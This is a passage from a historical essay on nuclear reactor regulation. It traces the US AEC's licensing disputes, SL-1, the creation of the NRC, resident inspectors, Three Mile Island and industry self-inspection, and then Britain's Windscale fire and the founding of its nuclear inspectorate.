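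The committee's doubts came out during budget hearings in Congress. On 28 June a congressman accused private industry of moving too slowly, and Strauss answered that the company would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, read the letter's conclusions into the record to support the AEC's request for more research money. He also told Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman, about the letter, most of which was still confidential.

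The AEC still had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee informed, but at first it offered Anderson the letter only if his committee would keep it confidential. The Joint Committee sent it back. The AEC also refused to give the governor of Michigan a copy. Fields and Price argued that advisers would be less frank if they expected their words to be published, and that outsiders would misread a document that was part of a longer discussion. These arguments had some merit, but in October the commissioners discovered that Price had given the company a copy in mid-June. They then released the whole letter and admitted that asking Congress to keep it confidential had been a mistake.

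By that time the company had its permit. Price's staff agreed that the committee had identified the right problems but thought the company and the AEC could solve them before the plant started up. They doubted that any research could rule out a meltdown, and relied on the containment building to hold the worst accident they considered credible. In early August the commissioners voted three to one to approve a conditional permit, with Murray against. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, said they would not ordinarily issue a permit without being satisfied about safety, but that waiting might delay a very important programme.

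Vance's remark is perhaps the case's best evidence that promoting reactors affected how the commission regulated them. The commissioners had read the warning and did not dispute it, but they took the risk of letting construction start, partly because they wanted the reactor.

### What Congress got in return for insurance

Anderson accused the AEC of "star chamber" proceedings, after the secret English court, and ordered a study of how the agency licensed reactors. To try to prevent a new law, the AEC released some older safeguards committee reports to the Joint Committee, but denied that this set a precedent. In December 1956 it also began to announce proposed permits in advance and publish the staff's reasons. It still opposed publishing every safeguards report, because it thought this would make the reports less candid. It also opposed holding a hearing on every reactor, which it thought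 would cause delay without improving safety.

The safeguards committee's members were less concerned about their privacy than the AEC was. When their chairman telephoned them that autumn, they agreed that the Joint Committee should have the older reports, though most did not want sharing reports to become routine.

Anderson's proposals might have stalled if the industry had not needed Congress to provide more accident insurance. Private insurers would cover each reactor for up to $60 million, far more than they offered any other industry but possibly much less than a serious accident would cost. Walker reports that a General Electric manager threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless the government added to this coverage. Anderson had helped write the bill to provide the extra coverage, and he attached his licensing reforms to it. The AEC disliked the reforms but did not want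 to endanger the insurance.

The Price-Anderson Act, passed in August 1957, provided $500 million of government cover above the private insurance. It also made the safeguards committee permanent by law, opened its safety reports on licensing cases to the public, and required a public hearing on every application for a power reactor. In the same month, the AEC issued its first operating licence for a privately owned power reactor, to an experimental General Electric plant in California that began to run at almost the same time.

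The study did not lead Congress to split the AEC. David Toll, the staff lawyer who wrote it, agreed with the agency that the case against a separate regulator was stronger then than it would be once nuclear power became a commercial business.

### The unions go to court

Three trade unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo had already challenged the Michigan permit, on 31 August 1956. Their motives were mixed. They wanted the government to build more nuclear power plants, and the Democrats on the Joint Committee had encouraged them to intervene in an election year. Mazuzan and Walker note that the case produced the first public hearing on the safety of an American reactor.

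The hearing ran on and off from January to August 1957 and showed how hard it was for outsiders to get information from the AEC. Price warned the agency's consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws by testifying, and no atomic expert volunteered to appear for the unions. The AEC later said the warning covered only work the consultants had done for it, but the hearing had already begun. The unions had more success with secret documents. They asked for 73, and after a review the AEC declassified all or part of 58. In the middle of the hearing, the AEC signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million worth of research and other help. Benjamin Sigal, the unions' lawyer, called the agency's two roles "an invitation to schizophrenia."

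Sigal questioned four members of the safeguards committee, who all stood by the 1956 letter but said that more information was now available. The physicist Hans Bethe, a consultant to the project, testified that operators could test the finished reactor by varying its power slightly at low levels, and so detect any dangerous instability long before it appeared at full power. Manson Benedict, one of the more cautious committee members, agreed in principle, but he wanted scientists to explain the Idaho reactor's behaviour before anyone tried this near Detroit.

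The AEC upheld the permit in December 1958 and again in May 1959, adding a requirement for technical reports every three months. The company kept building throughout. In June 1960 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal. The majority reasoned that Congress had required the AEC to issue an operating licence once a company had built its plant as agreed, so the AEC had to be as sure about safety at the start of construction as at the end. They also held that the AEC needed compelling reasons to allow a reactor near so many people.

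The Supreme Court reversed this ruling on 12 June 1961, by seven votes to two. Justice William Brennan wrote that the AEC had to make some finding about safety before construction, but could leave the definitive finding until the company applied to operate. Reactor designs were changing quickly, and builders might solve a problem as they worked. He dismissed the argument about the site. He also noted that Congress had known how the AEC issued permits and had not changed the procedure. Anderson had already complained when the government's lawyers made that last argument, telling them that the Joint Committee had held back its criticism only because the case was in court.

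Justice William Douglas, dissenting, thought that the final safety review would come too late. Once a company had spent millions, he wrote, the momentum would be on its side. The AEC answered that the company had knowingly accepted the risk and had no promise of a licence. Both points seem right, though incomplete. The AEC kept the legal power to refuse a licence, but it would have had to use it against a finished plant that it had helped to pay for.

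The Court did not decide whether the reactor was safe. The AEC allowed it to start up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of zirconium blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. The plant did not release dangerous amounts of radioactivity, so the staff had been right to trust its defences. But the cause was the kind of trivial detail that Brooks had warned about, and no one had found it during the hearing or five years of litigation.

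### SL-1 and the separation of 1961

The deadliest American reactor accident happened at a plant that did not need a licence. SL-1 was a small Army prototype at the AEC's test station in Idaho, meant to supply heat and electricity to remote radar posts. Section 110 exempted it because a contractor ran it for the AEC. On 3 January 1961, three servicemen were reassembling its control-rod equipment during a shutdown. One of them raised the central rod much too far by hand, for reasons that remain uncertain. The power surged within a fraction of a second, and the explosion killed all three.

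Some of the danger had been visible beforehand. Control rods had been sticking for months, and the design allowed a single rod to start the chain reaction. Teller's question about the worst accident was meant to expose that sort of weakness. The AEC had access to the plant because it owned it, and Congress had told the AEC's inspectors to check contractors as well as licensees. But the reactor had no licence that a regulator could withhold until somebody fixed the rods.

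In March 1961 the AEC took its regulatory staff away from the general manager, who was also responsible for building and promoting reactors. Price became director of regulation and reported directly to the five commissioners. The accident may have made the change easier to agree on, but Price and Mitchell had already described the same arrangement in 1956. They advised against it then because they expected it to duplicate administrative work and burden the commissioners.

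The change gave the regulators their own reporting line to the agency's commissioners. It did not cover reactors like SL-1, which remained exempt from licensing. The commissioners who made the final decisions on private licences were also still in charge of making weapons and promoting nuclear power. That arrangement lasted until Congress voted to break up the AEC in 1974.

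## How did US inspectors come to work inside the plants?

Until 1978, American reactor inspectors worked from regional offices and travelled to the plants. That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had replaced the AEC as regulator in 1975, began to give them permanent offices on site. The NRC had decided to do this before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, but the accident led it to put at least two inspectors at most plants instead of one.

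### Breaking up the AEC

In 1957 the staff lawyer David Toll expected the case for a separate regulator to grow once nuclear power became a commercial business, and by 1974 it had. A report by the Senate Committee on Government Operations, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), counted 43 reactors making 6% of the country's electricity, and cited projections of 1,000 reactors making 60% by 2000. The projected number of reactors was about ten times too high, but Congress thought it was preparing for an industry of that size.

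The AEC had also lost much of the public's trust. Walker describes disputes over the warm water that plants released into rivers and lakes, over low-level radiation, and over a plan to bury waste in a Kansas salt mine, which ended in embarrassment in 1972. Hearings on whether emergency cooling systems would work took 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. Critics blamed the AEC's double role. President Nixon, facing the energy crisis of 1973–74, wanted an agency that could concentrate on licensing, and presumably do it faster. Both supporters and opponents of nuclear power could therefore favor splitting the AEC, though they hoped for opposite results.

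The Senate committee called the AEC's regulatory side "weak and undernourished." Regulation had 1,400 of the agency's 7,439 staff. Its share of the AEC's budget for civilian reactor development and regulation was already growing quickly, from $9 million of $239 million in 1969 to $54 million of $386 million in 1974. The administration's bill would have moved the development work elsewhere and left the regulatory division as it was, under a single director. The committee removed the director's post, reasoning that commissioners with no reactors to develop would have time to supervise the regulators themselves.

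President Ford signed the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974) on 11 October 1974. The act abolished the AEC, transferred licensing and regulation to the NRC, and gave most of the AEC's other work, including weapons, to a new Energy Research and Development Administration. About 1,970 employees went to the NRC and 6,320 to the research agency. The research agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle, *Atomic Fission*, 2025).

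The NRC inherited the AEC's powers to license, inspect, demand records and issue subpoenas. Its five commissioners serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The Act lets the President remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Unlike the AEC's regulators, the NRC got its own research office, and other federal agencies had to give it information and physical access to their facilities. It also gained authority over new government reactors that supplied power to a utility's customers or demonstrated a commercial design. A remote military prototype like the Army's SL-1 would probably still have been exempt.

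### Making directors report defects

Section 206 of the Act made individuals responsible for reporting safety problems. Directors and responsible officers of any firm that builds, owns, operates or supplies components for a licensed plant must notify the NRC immediately if they obtain information that reasonably indicates a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard," or a breach of the rules relating to such a hazard. They are exempt only if they actually know that the NRC already has adequate information. Anyone who knowingly and consciously fails to report faces a civil penalty.

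This duty also applied to companies that ordinary inspections could easily miss. A valve manufacturer usually has no reactor licence to lose, but its engineers may be the first to notice that a valve fails in the same way at several plants.

The Senate committee's bill would have required all employees to report defects. Under the final wording, an engineer who finds a defect has no personal duty to tell the NRC, and a senior officer has one only after the information reaches that officer. A company might therefore comply with section 206 for some time while a defect goes unreported, if the information is slow to reach senior officers. The NRC tried to prevent this in 1977 by requiring firms to have procedures for evaluating possible defects and informing a responsible officer. If an employer fires an engineer for going to the NRC anyway, the engineer can complain to the Secretary of Labor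 within 180 days and seek reinstatement with back pay.

### From regional visits to a permanent post

In the 1970s, inspectors typically visited an operating plant about twice a month, for two to five days each time. Ernst Volgenau, who directed the NRC's inspection office, explained the reasoning to the commissioners in *NRC Inspection Alternatives* (1977). He wrote that safety "cannot be inspected into a plant" and that it came from conservative design, good people and good management. Inspectors therefore concentrated on whether the company had sound systems for checking its own work. They spent about a quarter of their time at the plants and most of the rest in the office, preparing for visits and writing them up. Volgenau acknowledged that this was a weakness of the system, because inspectors had to put considerable confidence in the company's records.

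The AEC had begun a trial of an alternative in June 1974, a few months before Congress abolished it. It moved two inspectors to places from which each could cover two nearby reactor sites. By the time the trial ended in late 1976, the inspectors were spending more time on site and knew the plants better. Volgenau's staff then estimated what five arrangements would require in 1981:

| Arrangement | Inspection office staff | Cost | Hours on site |
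|---|---|---|---|
| Visits from regional offices, as before | 925 | $43.1 million | 175,000 |
| Inspectors based near clusters of sites | 1,098 | $51.3 million | 220,000 |
| Full-time inspectors at every reactor site | 1,147 | $55.4 million | 375,000 |
| The same, with round-the-clock presence at operating reactors | 1,410 | $66.9 million | 825,000 |
| The same, with an inspector always in the control room | 1,784 | $80.5 million | 1,320,000 |

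Volgenau recommended full-time inspectors at every site, which would more than double the hours on site for about 30% more money. On these figures, the average cost of an hour on site kept falling as coverage increased, so the case against round-the-clock inspection depended on how useful the extra hours would be. Volgenau expected little significant activity at night and doubted that the work would keep a highly qualified inspector busy. The assumption about quiet nights was weak, since the Three Mile Island accident began at about four in the morning. However, an inspector in the control room might not have helped, because he would have been looking at the same instruments that misled the operators.

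President Carter asked the NRC in April 1977 to put resident inspectors at reactor sites, and the commissioners approved the plan in June. *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, says that twenty inspectors started work at the sites in 1978.

Some members of Congress worried that one person could not know enough about every part of a plant. They also feared that daily contact with its staff would make inspectors less objective. Volgenau had conceded that his preferred option made this more likely than regional visits or clusters did. The NRC's answer was to choose mature inspectors, limit how long they stayed at one site, keep them in touch with regional supervisors, and continue to send specialists from the regions. The trial had produced no clear evidence that inspectors became less objective, but it involved only two people.

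### The access rule

Section 50.70 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.70) requires companies to open their records, premises, activities and licensed nuclear materials to inspection, according to the text on FindLaw. It applies to applicants as well as licence holders, so the NRC can inspect before construction starts. Because the rule covers activities, an inspector can watch a pump test instead of reading about it afterwards. The inspection must relate to the licence or permit and be necessary for the purposes of the nuclear laws. This could protect a company's unrelated businesses, but it does little to limit inspections inside a reactor building.

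The company must also provide a rent-free office and pay for its heat, air conditioning, light, power sockets and cleaning, while the NRC brings its own furniture and communication equipment. For a site with one reactor, the rule suggests 250 square feet, enough for a full-time inspector, a part-time secretary and visiting NRC staff. The office must be convenient to the plant and give the inspector "both visual and acoustic privacy," so a worker can talk to the inspector without being seen or overheard by a manager.

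Once inspectors have shown identification and met the plant's requirements for security, radiation protection and personal safety, the company must give them "immediate unfettered access," equivalent to that of regular employees. For example, if a properly trained mechanic can enter the pump room without an escort, the inspector can too. Greher, Thompson and Slider (1980), in *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program*, found that resident inspectors were already inspecting without escorts and getting documents themselves.

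The ban on announcing an inspector applies to contractors as well as employees, and covers the inspector's continued presence as well as his arrival. It helps stop people from phoning ahead to say that the resident inspector is on his way to the control room or that a team from the regional office has arrived, though it can hardly hide that the resident is at work. Section 50.70 does not say that employees must answer an inspector's questions. The NRC can use a subpoena for that, but in ordinary inspections it depends on people being willing to talk.

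### Why a nuclear plant cannot insist on a warrant

Many American businesses can turn away an inspector who has no warrant. In September 1975 an inspector from the federal workplace safety agency tried to inspect the working areas of an electrical and plumbing firm in Pocatello, Idaho. The firm's president, Bill Barlow, refused to let him in. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, decided in May 1978, the Supreme Court ruled for Barlow, five votes to three. It held that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches protects business premises, and that Congress could not authorise warrantless inspections of nearly every workplace in the country.

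The ruling still let inspectors get a warrant without suspecting a violation. They could instead show a judge that they had chosen the firm under a neutral plan, such as one based on its industry's accident record. They could also get the warrant without telling the firm.

The Court also kept an exception for closely regulated industries. In earlier cases it had accepted that Congress could allow warrantless inspections of liquor sellers and gun dealers, who know when they enter the business that the government will monitor them. In a 1987 case about a Brooklyn junkyard, it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law must give owners notice of what to expect and limit the inspectors' discretion.

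Nuclear plants appear to meet these conditions easily. A serious accident could harm thousands of people, surprise inspections make violations harder to hide, and every company that has owned an American power reactor has had a licence and could expect to be inspected. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because section 50.70 puts few limits on when inspectors come or what they look at, though it makes clear to owners that they will come.

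The Supreme Court has not decided whether reactors fall under the exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. In a 2015 case about hotels, it listed the industries it had recognised as closely regulated, which were liquor, guns, mines and junkyards. A federal appeals court applied the exception to drug tests at a Nebraska nuclear plant in 1988. The issue may seldom arise because a company that locked out an inspector would be breaking rules it must follow to keep its licence. Barlow needed no federal licence to install plumbing, so the inspector had much less leverage over him.

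### What people knew before Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve opened at the second Three Mile Island reactor and failed to close. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Emergency pumps started automatically, but the operators misread what was happening and cut the pumps' flow to a trickle. Part of the core melted, but the containment building held. Walker cites an estimate that 14 or 15 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor.

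Much the same thing had happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. A relief valve stuck open. Water was boiling into steam inside the reactor system, and the steam pushed water up into the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure. The operators saw the level in the tank rise, concluded that there was too much water in the system, and turned off the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they recognised the problem and closed a second valve. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, and the fuel was not damaged.

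A presidential commission led by John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, later investigated who had known about this. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox had understood the danger, and in February 1978 one of them warned colleagues that the same mistake at higher power could have uncovered the core. The engineer asked the company to give operators clearer instructions. A year later, managers were still discussing the matter and the company had not sent the instructions.

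NRC staff had also investigated the Ohio event, but did not warn other plants that operators might turn off the pumps. James Creswell, an inspector in the NRC's Chicago regional office, spent more than a year pressing his superiors about problems at Davis-Besse. He finally met with two commissioners on 22 March 1979, six days before the accident.

The problem was a failure to pass on information, not a lack of inspection rights. The operator had reported the valve failure, the NRC had sent people to look, and the manufacturer had an accurate explanation in its files, but that explanation did not reach the operators in Pennsylvania. Walker says the NRC recognised only belatedly that similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and that nobody had absorbed the information or passed it on. Section 206 should have helped, since it covered manufacturers, but it placed the duty on directors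 and officers, and the people who saw the danger most clearly were neither.

### More residents and stricter reports

In July 1979 the commissioners decided to put at least two resident inspectors at most sites, and three at sites with three reactors. According to Greher and colleagues, the NRC had 57 residents at the end of November 1979 and planned to have 157 by the following autumn, including 135 for 63 sites with reactors that were operating or about to start. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that every operating plant had resident inspectors by 1981. Each plant still has at least two, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026), even after changes that the NRC expects to cut its routine inspection hours by 38%. The country has reactors at a little over fifty sites, so there are now probably somewhat more than a hundred resident inspectors.

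Early resident inspectors spent more than half their time inspecting, compared with about a quarter for regional inspectors. Adding a second resident partly addressed Congress's worry about objectivity, because each could notice if the other became too friendly with the company. Plant managers told interviewers that they liked having residents, who could explain the rules and discuss technical problems with the NRC on their behalf, but they would not say that residents made the plants safer. Their reluctance is hard to interpret, because agreeing would have meant admitting that the plant needed outside help.

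Adding resident inspectors solved only part of the problem, because each one gets to know a single site well, and the warning about Three Mile Island had come from a plant in another state. The NRC therefore also set up an Office for Analysis and Evaluation of Operational Data to study reports from all the plants together.

The accident also changed how operators report events. The NRC's regional office had learned of it nearly four hours after it began, and the first inspectors arrived about two hours after that. In 1980 the NRC began to require operators to telephone within an hour of serious events, and Congress made immediate notice of certain accidents a condition of reactor licences. Until 1984, each plant's licence largely determined which events needed a written report. Rules that took effect that year replaced these separate requirements with one set of criteria for the whole industry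 and eliminated many trivial reports. Operators at first had 30 days to submit a written report, and now have 60.

The operator's report on an event must explain the cause, what the operator did about it, and any similar events that the operator knows of at the same plant. Others are mainly responsible for finding similar events at other plants. Section 190 of the Atomic Energy Act, an older provision reprinted in NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Legislation*, makes it easier for operators to be candid because it bars the use of these reports as evidence in a suit for damages.

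### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities had learned that an accident at one company's plant could threaten every other company's business. In December 1979 they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body in Atlanta, and every nuclear plant operator joined. Its first chief executive was Eugene Wilkinson, a retired admiral who had commanded the first nuclear submarine.

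The institute sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes engineers and operators on loan from other companies, who spend around two weeks watching work and interviewing people. They compare the plant with the best practice in the industry, while NRC inspectors mainly check whether it meets the legal requirements. The institute grades the plant from one to five and discusses the grade privately with the chief executive. A poor grade can raise the plant's insurance costs. Executives also hear how their plants compare at an annual meeting.

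This gives the institute information that the NRC finds hard to obtain. An operator may tell a visiting colleague that his supervisor ignores complaints, because the colleague cannot fine anyone and has probably had a similar supervisor. Many of the institute's findings concern training, morale and management, which can be poor even when a plant breaks no rules. The institute also collects reports of minor problems that fall below the NRC's threshold, looks for patterns, and sends all its members the kind of warning that Three Mile Island's operators needed in 1978.

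The NRC has legal power to demand much of this information, but if it used that power freely, people might stop providing it. The NRC and the institute have agreed that NRC staff may read the institute's evaluations at the plant without the reports becoming public. Campaigners later challenged this arrangement in court.

The institute cannot close a plant, and its members fund it. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, it criticised the management for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early the next year the institute sent a severe letter about the operating company's executives to its board, and the two most senior executives soon left. The institute had known more than the NRC about how the company was run, but its advice seems to have had much more effect once the reactors were shut and the owners needed the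 NRC's permission to restart them.

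## Why did Britain create a nuclear inspectorate only after the Windscale fire?

Until 1960 Britain had no government inspectors whose job was to prevent reactor accidents. The Atomic Energy Authority, a state corporation that Parliament created in 1954, designed the country's reactors, ran them and checked their safety itself. In October 1957 one of these reactors caught fire at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England. Less than two years later, Parliament passed an Act that required reactor owners to get a licence and admit inspectors. The Act did not apply to Windscale, even though the fire there is the usual explanation for it.

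### An operator that checked itself

The Authority took over the atomic programme from the Ministry of Supply and started with nearly 20,000 employees, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. It made plutonium for bombs and developed power reactors. The law gave it an absolute duty to prevent radiation from its sites from hurting people or damaging property, so it had to pay compensation even for an accident that was nobody's fault. It also needed ministers' permission to discharge radioactive waste. But the government had no code for building or running its reactors safely, as the minister Reginald Maudling acknowledged when he presented the licensing bill to the Commons in February 1959 (Hansard). Officials still had their powers of entry from 1946, but Parliament had intended them for finding unauthorised atomic work.

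The electricity boards, which were building the first commercial nuclear power stations, also relied on the Authority. The Authority was a consultant on every station and advised the owners on safety. In April 1958 an MP asked what directions the government had given the Central Electricity Generating Board about radiation from a breakdown. The answer in Hansard was "None, Sir," because the board had designed its reactors in close consultation with the Authority's Health and Safety Branch.

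### The fire

The two Windscale reactors, called piles, made plutonium for weapons. Air blew through a graphite core to cool the uranium fuel. Neutrons knock the atoms in graphite out of place, which stores energy in it. Operators had to heat the graphite periodically to release this energy gradually, and they began one such heating on 7 October 1957. Batten (2011), in *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation*, explains that some of the graphite kept its stored energy, so the operators heated it again. This time the temperature rose faster than they expected. A can of uranium fuel burst, and the uranium caught fire in the stream of air. Staff brought the fire under control with water on the morning of 11 October.

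Filters on the chimneys caught much of the radioactive material, but about 20,000 curies of iodine-131 escaped, more than a thousand times the estimate for Three Mile Island. Cows ate the contaminated grass, and the iodine became concentrated in their milk. The plant's health staff had no recommended limit for iodine in milk, so they agreed on their own, 0.1 microcuries per litre. Some samples contained eight times as much. The general manager banned the sale of local milk on 12 October, and the ban grew to cover about 600 farms and lasted six weeks for some of them. A committee of the Medical Research Council reviewed these measures only afterwards.

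### What Penney and Fleck found

The Authority appointed the first inquiry itself, with Sir William Penney, the head of its weapons group, as chairman. The National Archives lists the other members as the deputy director of the Authority's Harwell laboratory and two engineering professors, with the Authority's secretary also serving as secretary to the inquiry. The inquiry sat for nine days, interviewed 37 people and examined 73 exhibits, according to the summary of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*.

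MPs asked whether Penney's inquiry was independent enough. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan said he could think of nobody else who knew as much as Penney and had not been directly involved in that part of the work. When he presented a less technical version of the report on 8 November, he admitted, according to Hansard, that all the real experts worked for the Authority in one way or another. In 1956, American officials had cited a similar shortage of experts to argue against a separate regulator.

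The Authority itself concluded, in a passage a peer quoted in Hansard later that month, that the pile had poor instruments and that the staff had made errors of judgement. It traced those errors to weaknesses in its organisation. Macmillan asked Sir Alexander Fleck, the chairman of Imperial Chemical Industries, to look into the weaknesses through three committees, on organisation, health and safety, and the technical lessons. Fleck knew how to run a large industrial company, so he could judge the Authority's structure himself, but Macmillan said Fleck would have to rely largely on the Authority's people for the technical questions.

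The organisation committee called for changes to the Authority's industrial group, which ran Windscale, and for new senior technical posts. It warned that the posts would be hard to fill and that the Authority should not rush to fill them. The Authority's chairman told Macmillan, in a letter printed in Hansard in January 1958, that it had accepted the scheme in general and begun to recruit. After the health and safety report, the Authority strengthened its Safety Branch. These reforms improved the Authority's checks on itself but gave no outside body the power to check it.

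### Two weeks in 1958

The Labour MP Roy Mason asked for an independent inspectorate on 11 November 1957, a month after the fire. A junior minister replied that the Authority had written safety regulations for the new power station at Bradwell and that its permanent safety staff were drafting a code. On 27 January 1958 another Labour MP, Arthur Palmer, asked whether the government was considering independent inspectors for all nuclear sites. Maudling replied only that the Authority should study Fleck's safety report first, according to Hansard.

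Two weeks later the government announced a system of licences and inspection for reactors owned by anyone other than the Authority. Owners would have to pay for radiation damage even if they had not been negligent, up to a limit of £5 million per installation, and they would have to carry insurance or hold enough cash to cover this. According to the announcement in Hansard, insurers had already told ministers that they were ready to provide the cover.

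Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, introduced the bill in the House of Lords that November, and it became law on 9 July 1959 as the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act. His ministry set up the inspectorate in 1960, according to The National Archives' *Records of the Inspectorate of Nuclear Installations and successors*. It later became the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII). Ministers also appointed an advisory committee of safety experts, chaired by Fleck.

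### Did the fire cause the inspectorate?

History of Occupational Safety and Health's *Inspectorates* gives the usual account, that the inspectorate originated "in the ashes" of the fire. The inspectorate did come after the fire, and MPs demanded one because of Windscale. But Nuclear Engineering International reports that an independent inspectorate had already been proposed and that the fire hastened its creation. The magazine doesn't say who proposed it or when, so its report alone is weak evidence.

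The records on insurance are stronger. Britain's insurers formed a pool to share nuclear risks in 1956, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage*. In November of that year, a senior official at the Board of Trade called the insurance of reactors an "important and difficult problem." By April 1957, Batten found, the insurers were reporting that almost the whole British market could offer cover for building, owning and running reactors. All this happened before the fire, which helps to explain how the government could announce a liability limit and the insurers' agreement only two weeks after Maudling had declined to commit himself, hardly enough time for ministers to have worked them out.

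The Act also dealt with liability, a different problem from the one at Windscale. According to Hansard, Mills told the Lords that a business which had to balance its accounts could not operate with unlimited liability. The electricity boards and any private owners had to be able to insure, so the law had to define their risk. A licence helped by settling who was liable, for which site and from what date. The first privately owned research reactor, at Aldermaston, had just started up, and the first power stations were about two years from loading fuel. Ministers also kept insisting that the Windscale accident could not happen at those stations, which suggests that it was not their main reason for regulating them.

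Insurers probably influenced the terms as well. *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* (Kyrtsis and Rentetzi, 2021) shows that by 1959 European insurers were pressing for a limit per installation as well as per accident, with the state responsible for the rest. The British scheme was close to this. A licensee's £5 million of cover had to last the life of the site, unless the minister ordered fresh cover after a dangerous accident, and Parliament would decide how to handle larger claims. Opposition peers disliked the limit, and one said that even £50 million of cover would cost very little more if ministers were right about the risk. Mills, who had already told the House that claims from the Windscale fire came to less than £100,000, replied that ministers had consulted insurers and other experts and discussed the question internationally, and that the consensus was that £5 million should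 be enough.

On this evidence, Britain would probably have had some kind of nuclear licensing by the early 1960s even without the fire. The fire made licensing urgent and gave ministers a figure for what an accident might cost. It may also have made inspection a larger part of the scheme than insurance alone required, though this isn't clear from the published debates.

In the Commons, Sir Frank Soskice, for Labour, objected that the government already had the power it needed. The 1946 Act let a minister require licences for atomic plant, and Soskice asked why owners should need a second one. Maudling had said only that the old power could not give "regular and definite assurance" of high safety standards. He may have been referring to the lack of inspectors trained in reactor safety to enforce the 1946 Act.

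### What the inspectors could do

The *Nuclear Installations Act 1965* consolidated the 1959 Act with later changes, and section 24 set out the inspectors' powers. They could enter a licensed site "at all reasonable times," bring equipment, and carry out any tests and inspections they considered necessary. They did not need a warrant or the owner's agreement, and the section did not require them to give notice.

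Inspectors could demand information, or ask to see documents, from the licensee and from anyone with duties on or connected with the site, including welders and outside contractors as well as managers. Unlike the 1946 Act, section 24 obliged people to give inspectors information but gave inspectors no right to copy documents. It did not say whether staff had to answer on the spot. After a serious accident, inspectors could also enter any place, vehicle, ship or aircraft involved.

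The limits on these powers were modest. An inspector had to show written authority if asked. Before running a test, she had to consult suitable staff to make sure it would not cause danger, which was sensible because a routine operation had started the Windscale fire. Inspectors could require only information about the use of the site or, after an accident, the nuclear material involved. Anyone who failed to provide it could offer a reasonable excuse as a defence.

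Someone who obstructed an inspector could get up to three months in prison and a £50 fine. Anyone, including an inspector, who without the minister's permission disclosed information obtained under the Act could get up to two years in prison. A company had more to fear from losing its licence than from the penalty for obstruction. The minister could also make licensees repay the cost of the inspectors.

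From the mid-1970s the inspectors instead used Britain's general workplace safety law, which let them require people to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers were true.

### Making the operator argue its case

The minister could attach any conditions to a licence that he thought fit in the interests of safety, and could add more at any time. The bill, as quoted in Hansard, mentioned a system for detecting and recording radiation on the site. Mills expected other conditions to cover the plant's location, design, construction, operation and maintenance. Only a company or other corporate body could hold a licence, and it could not transfer the licence.

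British regulators came to rely less on detailed rules than on the **safety case**, the operator's written argument, with evidence, that its plant is safe. It identifies what could go wrong, explains what would prevent or contain each accident, and states the limits within which the argument holds. The inspectorate then looks for gaps. Edward Teller's committee had asked American designers for something similar in the late 1940s, and American applicants still submit safety analyses, so the two countries differ partly in emphasis. But a British operator has to defend its own reasoning, while an American inspector more often checks whether the operator has met an NRC requirement.

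This gives the regulator a different kind of information. In the example of cooling lines A and B, the operator would explain in the safety case how much cooling the plant needs in an accident, why two lines are enough, how deep a crack each can tolerate, and how often they must be checked for cracks. An inspector who had read it would know long before March that the argument depended on two pipes of the same age and steel. She would still need someone to tell her about the crack, but if it went deeper than the case allowed, the manager would have to repair the pipe or produce a new argument, and could not just decide that it would last until October.

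Operators did not always give the regulator their reasoning early. In the early 1970s the NII stopped the construction of two reactors at Hartlepool because an inspector was unhappy with the boiler design. The redesign took nearly 18 months and cost the Central Electricity Generating Board a great deal of money. The board worried that inspectors would demand more late changes, which led to a new kind of safety report that the regulator receives before construction starts. Nuclear Engineering International describes these events in a report on the inspectorate's fortieth anniversary. The regulator got earlier information because it had shown that it would stop a half-built plant, which Justice Douglas had doubted American regulators would do.

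Safety cases also go out of date. By 1980 the owners of Britain's oldest nuclear power stations planned to run them beyond their expected life of 20 to 25 years. The NII developed a periodic review in which it and the operators looked for signs of ageing and decided what the plants needed to keep running. The first review was at Bradwell in 1987. The reviews generally led to significant safety improvements, so the original safety cases had evidently not been enough.

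The method's main weakness is that a company may have a good safety case that it doesn't fully understand. At the anniversary conference in 1999, John Cowley, a deputy chief inspector, asked whether licensees' staff knew enough "to understand and own the safety case." Companies were cutting jobs and giving more safety work to contractors. The NII had added a licence condition to control such changes, which let it examine a company's organisation as well as its equipment.

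Lorraine Mann, who campaigned against nuclear waste dumping in Scotland, told the same conference that workers would report problems to her group that they would not report to the NII. People had heard workers from Dounreay, the Authority's site in the far north of Scotland, saying in pubs that some of the safety procedures were rubbish, a complaint that an operator is unlikely to include in its safety case.

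### The long exemption

Mills gave several reasons for leaving the Authority out of the 1959 Act. Its reactors were mostly experimental, so inspectors would have to follow the work from day to day and know as much about advanced research as the Authority's scientists. The government thought this unnecessary and perhaps impossible. Such close inspection would also have required a much larger inspectorate. The Authority already had its absolute duty to prevent harm, and it was carrying out Fleck's reforms. Maudling expressed the problem by asking, in Latin, who would guard the guards.

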